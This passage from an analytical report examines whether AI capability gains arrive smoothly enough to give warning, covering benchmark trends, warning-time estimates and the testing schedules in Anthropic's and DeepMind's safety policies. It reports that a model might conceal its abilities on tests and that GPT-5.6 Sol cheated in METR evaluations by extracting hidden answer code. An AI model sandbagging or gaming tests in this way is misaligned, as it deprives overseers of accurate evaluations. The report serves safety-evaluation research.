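Byrnes illustrates the danger with an imaginary designer, Ev, who created humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to leave many descendants. She gave them a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, and both worked well in Africa at the time. When she returns, humans have changed their surroundings by inventing things like ice cream and contraception, and the same drives no longer suit her purpose. An AI that keeps making discoveries would likewise give itself options that its developers never tested it on.

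Quintin Pope had argued in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the usual comparison with evolution fails because humanity's leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. Other animals pass on very little of what they learn, so a great deal changed once humans could hand down knowledge. Language models already absorb human knowledge in bulk, so Pope does not expect that leap to happen again. Byrnes replies that this accounts for passing ideas on, but not for selecting good ones and building on them without human help.

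Byrnes also answers Beren Millidge, who argued that alignment should generalise further than capabilities because knowing what one wants is easier than knowing how to get it. A person who doesn't know how to make a plague can still firmly oppose making one, and an AI could learn such preferences before it had the abilities to act on them. Byrnes accepts that this could work while people supervise every step, but doubts that they will.

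Byrnes expects a slower change than the scenario's name suggests. He would bet that it will be more gradual than a single training run. He imagines a transition of perhaps a couple of years, and expects people to waste that time.

The reanalysis tests little of this. It compared ways of scoring answers that finished models had given, whereas Byrnes describes a system that keeps learning. It also measured only capability, while half of the sharp left turn is the claim that good behaviour fails to carry over. And if the models of early 2025 lacked the crucial combination of abilities, smooth scores for even earlier models are weak evidence about what happens when a system acquires it.

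That last point also weakens the defenders' case, because they cannot use those models as evidence for their own prediction. To test it properly, researchers would need to follow a system that learns continually and check whether it keeps behaving well as it moves into new fields.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The assumption about general capability is easier to compare with data. The research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but advised caution with estimates from before 2023.

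Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Data from METR show a similar acceleration, of 40%. METR is an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person.

The faster period looks like a steeper line rather than a step. In a later analysis, Epoch AI describes the advance since September 2024 as linear, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and o1 scored 142.7 that December, a gain that would take about five months at the trend rate. The 90% interval for o1-mini alone is 5 points wide, so the size of that gain is uncertain. From o1 to o3 in April 2025, the score rose by another 4.4 points,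 almost exactly the trend rate.

This moderately supports approximate continuity. Although a new training method changed the pace, the index shows no leap of several years' progress at once. But Epoch plots the index against release dates, and the assumption is about inputs. Checking whether ability jumped relative to inputs would require knowing how much computation and research effort companies put into reasoning models, and they publish little about either.

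Epoch AI has combined the index with estimates of training computation to separate the effect of more computation from that of better software. This is closer to the right comparison, but a jump in ability at a fixed amount of computation would count as better software, and someone would still need to check whether research effort had grown to match.

The line is also straight partly because of how Epoch draws it. The frontier combines the best models from several companies, and Globaia, a site that republishes Epoch's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the lead passed from one laboratory to another. One company's progress could be much more uneven than the combined line. The scale matters too, as it did for GPT-3's arithmetic. To compare rates of progress, Epoch takes the logarithm of METR's task lengths, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. The same data plotted in hours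 would curve steeply upward.

### ARC-AGI-3 and what an average hides

ARC-AGI-3 gives a very different picture of 2026. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar, game-like environments that an AI has to figure out for itself. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, the highest score among leading models was 0.5% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). On its standard test, the foundation reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early September.

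That is extremely fast in calendar time, though not quite a leap from nothing to mastery, because the July score falls in between. If one treats the scores as success rates, the odds of success roughly tripled each month, both from March to July and from July to September. The rise looks steady on that scale, but the scale was chosen afterwards to fit three points, and nobody could have relied on it in March. It is also impossible to tell from the scores whether ability jumped relative to inputs, because they come from two companies' models and neither company has disclosed enough about the training.

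On the same September day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% when run with different software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The 37-point difference required no further training. Shah and colleagues had warned about such gains from elicitation. They wrote that a company can choose when to introduce its own new technique, but if outsiders discover one that works on a model already in public use, many people gain abilities that no safety test has covered.

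Epoch's index advanced at about its usual pace while the ARC-AGI-3 scores soared. This is what one should expect of a broad measure. If one test out of 50 goes from 0% to 90%, a simple average of all 50 rises by 1.8 points. (Epoch's method is more elaborate than a simple average, but it too limits the influence of any one test.)

GPT-6 Astra is a real example from another index, the Intelligence Index, which is a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, it performed about as well on this index as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its hallucination rate, or how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit ignorance, fell from 92% to 51% on one test. It also scored 7 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a separate index of coding agents. Someone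 who watched only the Intelligence Index would have missed both changes.

DeepMind's plan allows for narrow jumps like these because a model's other weaknesses are expected to limit the harm. This reasoning holds only while those weaknesses remain. In the capability overhang that Krakovna's group described, the system is limited by only one missing skill, and a jump in that skill would hardly change an average over 50 benchmarks.

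## Warning time when progress is smooth

DeepMind's plan relies on smooth progress to give its engineers time to react. This warning time runs from the first detectable sign of a dangerous ability to the point at which the ability can do serious harm. The formula behind the reanalysis allows a rough estimate of how long it might be.

### An estimate from the 2023 formula

Schaeffer and colleagues derived a model's exact-match score from a power law for its loss. With the exponent a written as a positive number, the formula is

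success rate = e^(−L · (N/c)^(−a))

where L is the length of the answer in tokens, N is the scale and c is a constant. They did not use it to estimate warning time, so the figures that follow are an illustration and not a result of theirs. To go from a success rate s₁ to a higher rate s₂, scale has to grow by a factor of

N₂/N₁ = (ln s₁ / ln s₂)^(1/a)

The multiple of scale needed to climb from 5% to 80% success does not depend on the length of the answer. With a at 0.5, a 100-token answer needs 400 times the scale of a five-token answer to reach any given success rate. If developers multiply scale by a constant factor each year, the climb takes the same time for both answers. In this model, Barak's long chains of steps delay an ability without making it arrive more abruptly.

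For the success rate to rise from 5% to 80%, the loss has to fall 13.4-fold. If a is 0.5, that takes 13.4 squared, or about 180, times the scale. The table shows how the wait until 80% success depends on how fast scale grows and on the success rate at which testers first notice the ability.

| Success rate at first sign | Growth in scale needed to reach 80% | Years at fourfold growth a year | Years at tenfold | Years at hundredfold |
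|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 times | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 430 times | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 960 times | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

DeepMind's plan cites fourfold growth in the computation used for the largest training runs. Better training methods add to that growth, so the faster columns are worth considering.

Noticing the ability at a 0.1% success rate instead of 5% adds about nine months of warning at the tenfold pace, but requires more attempts. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs 59 attempts if the model succeeds 5% of the time and about 3,000 if it succeeds 0.1% of the time.

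The estimate assumes that errors on different tokens are independent and that the loss on the task falls towards zero at a constant rate. It is very sensitive to the exponent, a. If a is 1, going from 5% to 80% takes 13 times the scale, or 1.1 years at the tenfold pace. If a is 0.25, it takes about 32,000 times the scale, or four and a half years.

GPT-3's three-digit addition scores show that the exponent may not stay constant. The exponent calculated from these scores is about 0.08 between the models with 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, 0.97 from 6.7 to 13 billion, and 0.94 from 13 to 175 billion. The first useful sign therefore came at 13 billion parameters, when the score was already 8%.

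Harm may also begin well below 80%. An attacker who can easily retry could be dangerous with a tool that works 5% of the time. Testers who notice the ability only at 5% would then have no warning, while testers who could detect it at 0.1% would have nine months at the tenfold pace.

People also need time to find out what a warning means. CSET reported that the biological-attack trials took about a year, which would be most of the time between 5% and 80% in the hundredfold column.

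### Test intervals and safety margins

AI companies have tried to get enough warning by setting how often they test and how early a test should trigger an alarm. Anthropic (2023) did this in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. The company promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved.

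Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning, with a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. Suppose a model would need slightly more than six times its current effective compute to reach the dangerous level, so the tests don't trigger a warning. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold, and another 1.5-fold increase would bring it to the dangerous level. At tenfold growth a year, that increase would take about two months, during which Anthropic could keep training the model while it completed the tests. If the tests triggered a warning and the required safeguards were not ready, the company would pause training.

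According to the policy, the buffer protects against "overshooting" a threshold. Developers train models in discrete sizes, and serious tests take time, so a model could pass the dangerous level between tests even if progress is smooth. The explanation mentions neither emergent abilities nor the reanalysis, although Schaeffer and colleagues had also named gaps between model sizes as one reason progress can look sudden.

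The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, set similar rules with less room for error. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It wanted tests that a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. Because the testing interval equals the safety margin, a model that narrowly failed the tests could reach the critical level just as the next round was due.

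The same sixfold margin in computation can allow different gains in ability. On the illustrative curve with a at 0.5, a sixfold increase in scale takes a model from 5% to 29%. With a at 1, it takes the model to 61%. A margin that is large enough for one ability may therefore be too small for another, and the company would have to know how steep the curve is before relying on the margin.

By October 2024 Anthropic had dropped the fixed buffer. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. It could not predict such a margin with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal for now, "where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

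That remark resembles DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity. Anthropic offers no evidence for it there and does not cite the reanalysis, so the remark cannot be attributed to the 2023 paper's influence. The admission about prediction fits the research better. On tasks where models were still guessing, the best forecast by Snell's group extended to 4.3 times as much computation, which is less than six times.

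Anthropic also extended its testing interval from three months to six for improvements made after training. It had found that the three-month schedule led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Its latest round of tests had been three days late, which it said gave the teams time to draw out more of the model's capabilities.

The same revision added a threshold for AI systems that can significantly speed up AI research. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company added it because such systems could lead to "rapid, unpredictable advances in AI" that outpace its ability to test for danger. Anthropic therefore expected progress to be smooth for the moment, but thought that AI systems speeding up AI research could change that.

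The version that took effect in July 2026 relies more on scheduled reports. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and its safeguards against them. It will also separately analyse any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to complete the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

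A fixed number of months covers more progress when progress is faster, so this schedule gives less protection when developers need more. In six months, scale grows about threefold if the pace is tenfold a year, and tenfold if the pace is a hundredfold a year. The separate analyses are supposed to fill the gap, but the 30 days begin only once Anthropic has recognised the increased risk. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

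Anthropic does define one threshold by speed. It will treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if overall capabilities improve twice as fast as before, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues. In its example, doubling the rate means that effective scale grows 81-fold each year instead of ninefold. On the illustrative curve, the rise from 5% to 80% would then take 1.2 years instead of 2.4.

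Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind does its main assessment of a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment if a later version is so much more capable that the earlier case for the model's safety might no longer hold. The framework's "alert thresholds" are meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment.

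DeepMind says it may test more often or change those thresholds "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". This is more flexible than a fixed factor of six, and it makes sense if nobody can calculate the right factor. But it depends on the company noticing the acceleration in time. The company is also allowed to loosen a threshold if a model triggers an alert and the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level.

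### Rare failures in a finished model

Developers can get a different kind of warning from an existing model. A safety test may contain a thousand queries, while users send billions a day to deployed language models. A failure that never occurs in testing may therefore occur soon after release, even though the model has not changed.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, developed a way to forecast such failures from a small test. Testers usually record one answer per query and note whether it is harmful. The team instead estimated the probability p that a query would produce the harmful behaviour, which can be slightly above zero even when the model refuses almost every time.

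The forecast concerns the most dangerous queries, because much of the risk lies there. The team converted each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

It then assumed that the highest score among n queries grows in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

highest ψ ≈ k · log n + d

It fitted the constants k and d to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line. (Hu's PassUntil law uses the same double logarithm, but with model size in place of the number of queries.)

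Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The line then predicts about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 2% for the worst of 100,000. A developer who collected one answer per query would probably have seen no failure in the first 1,000 queries and would have had no reason to expect the increase.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and the versions of them that had received only basic training, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer or a key word in it. This takes much less computation than generating many answers and judging whether each would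 help an attacker, but it is less realistic.

The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the team used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This advantage is important because a forecast that is too low could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

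The method requires the test queries to resemble the ones that users will send. In the experiments, both sets of queries came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not learn from their failures, as real attackers do, or share what worked. Jones and colleagues also warn that a forecast based on ten scores depends partly on which queries happened to be in the test.

A successful forecast gives a developer time to fix the problem between a small trial and a full release. It does not show what a larger model will be able to do, because it only covers more queries to the same model.

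### How a smooth curve can fail to warn

Better ways of using a finished model, which CSET warned about, can raise its ability within a day. The simplest is to have the model attempt a task repeatedly. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. If the user can tell which attempt worked, as a hacker usually can, the success rate has in effect risen from 5% to 64%. On the illustrative curve with a at 0.5, a developer would need about 45 times the scale to get the same improvement through training, which is more than a policy with a sixfold margin would cover.

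Anthropic's 2023 policy made some allowance for this. It counted a model as dangerous if further work, at up to 1% of the model's training cost, could bring out a dangerous ability. If a model turned out after release to be more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check how existing customers were using it. Anthropic expected the buffer to make complete withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. In its 2024 review, the company acknowledged that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as step-by-step prompting and choosing the best of several attempts, but it thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

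In its 2026 framework, DeepMind acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into bringing out an ability than DeepMind puts into testing for it. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect others to work harder than it does. A company is therefore likely to get its best warning about the abilities it wants to use itself.

Anthropic dropped its list of fixed tests in 2024 partly because such a list can miss abilities that nobody thought to measure. It wanted its staff to argue instead, from whatever evidence was most relevant, that a model was far from each threshold. That should catch more than a fixed list, but the company still has to think of a danger before it can set a threshold for it.

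A model might also hide what it can do. In 2023, Anthropic warned that a future model with bad goals could be aware enough to conceal its abilities on certain tests. Its scores could then stay low while its real ability improved. Adding test questions or using metrics that give partial credit would not solve this, since both work only if the model is trying to answer correctly.

### METR's time horizon

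METR's time horizon comes closest to the measure the LessWrong commenters had asked for in 2023. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, and reports how long people take on tasks that a model can complete half the time. Each task is scored as pass or fail, but the horizon can increase gradually because the tasks range from very short to very long. Unlike loss, the horizon also has a practical meaning.

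The horizon had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a dangerous project takes an expert 160 hours and the best model has a horizon of 20 hours, the horizon would reach 160 hours after three more doublings, or about a year at that rate.

In 2026 the strongest models began to exceed the range that the test could reliably measure. METR reported in May that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that. On 20 November, Kinniment and ten colleagues at METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They had added much longer tasks and more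 open-ended ones.

For the six months in between, METR's published trend could give little more than a lower limit on the time horizon of the strongest models. Extending the old line across the gap would not have revealed a change of pace. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would have roughly tripled in that time.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The account is second-hand, but it fits the earlier trend and gives no sign of a sudden leap during the period when the test could not measure the models' abilities.

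Cheating is another source of uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. Even a continuous metric can be hard to interpret if the model exploits the test, though safety testers also want to know whether a model can exploit software flaws.

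The November update also found that progress was uneven. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a program can check the answer, but this kind of training is harder when success is vague or slow to appear.

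Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend exaggerates what AI can do in real work. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of research tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. If he is right, warnings based on the chart will often come too early. That is safer than too late, but people may stop listening after several false alarms. His evidence is more reassuring about research than about hacking, because a hacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked, which makes hacking more like the tasks in METR's original test.

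### When the pace itself changes

The warning-time estimates above assume that scale grows at a constant rate. From August to October 2026, METR examined whether that was still true at Anthropic, with access to internal data and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the factor could be from 1.3 to 3, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

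On the illustrative curve, a factor of 2 shortens the time from 5% to 80% from 2.3 years to 1.1. Across the full range of METR's estimate, that time falls to between nine months and 1.7 years. This can happen without a sudden jump in any individual ability.

The estimate has serious weaknesses. It depends on an index of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying this evidence could help other developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

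The finding surprised people whose job is to watch for such changes. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Data from public models alone would have supported the view that the pace had not changed apart from one step up. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models, so people outside the company had less warning than people inside it.

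Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the report showed that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Her reading is reasonable given the doubled rate, but METR's headline figure is not enough to establish it. Anthropic's policy compares the current rate with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research, and METR's comparison period may have been slow.

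### Cybersecurity in 2026

In 2021, Steinhardt gave hacking as an example of an ability that might arrive too quickly for anyone to respond. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks how well AI systems carry out cyber tasks on their own. In May 2026, it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that new models had exceeded its earlier trend. Anyone who had planned defences around that trend would have expected these abilities later than they came, even if each model was only somewhat better than the one before.

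OpenAI's safety policy has two upper levels of risk, High and Critical. In February 2026 the company treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. The two designations were about seven months apart, roughly the time a fourfold increase in scale takes at a pace of tenfold a year. Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, a developer growing at that pace would have reached the next compute-based test at about the time of the second designation.

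The seven months are the time between two company decisions and may not match how fast the ability grew. OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution, so the model may not quite have reached that level, in which case the real interval was shorter. The public had even less notice of the Critical level. OpenAI first said on 7 August, 25 days before the designation, that it could not rule out that level for Astra.

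The company has responded by restricting access. In November it offered another model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to security customers it had approved, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, the model had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.
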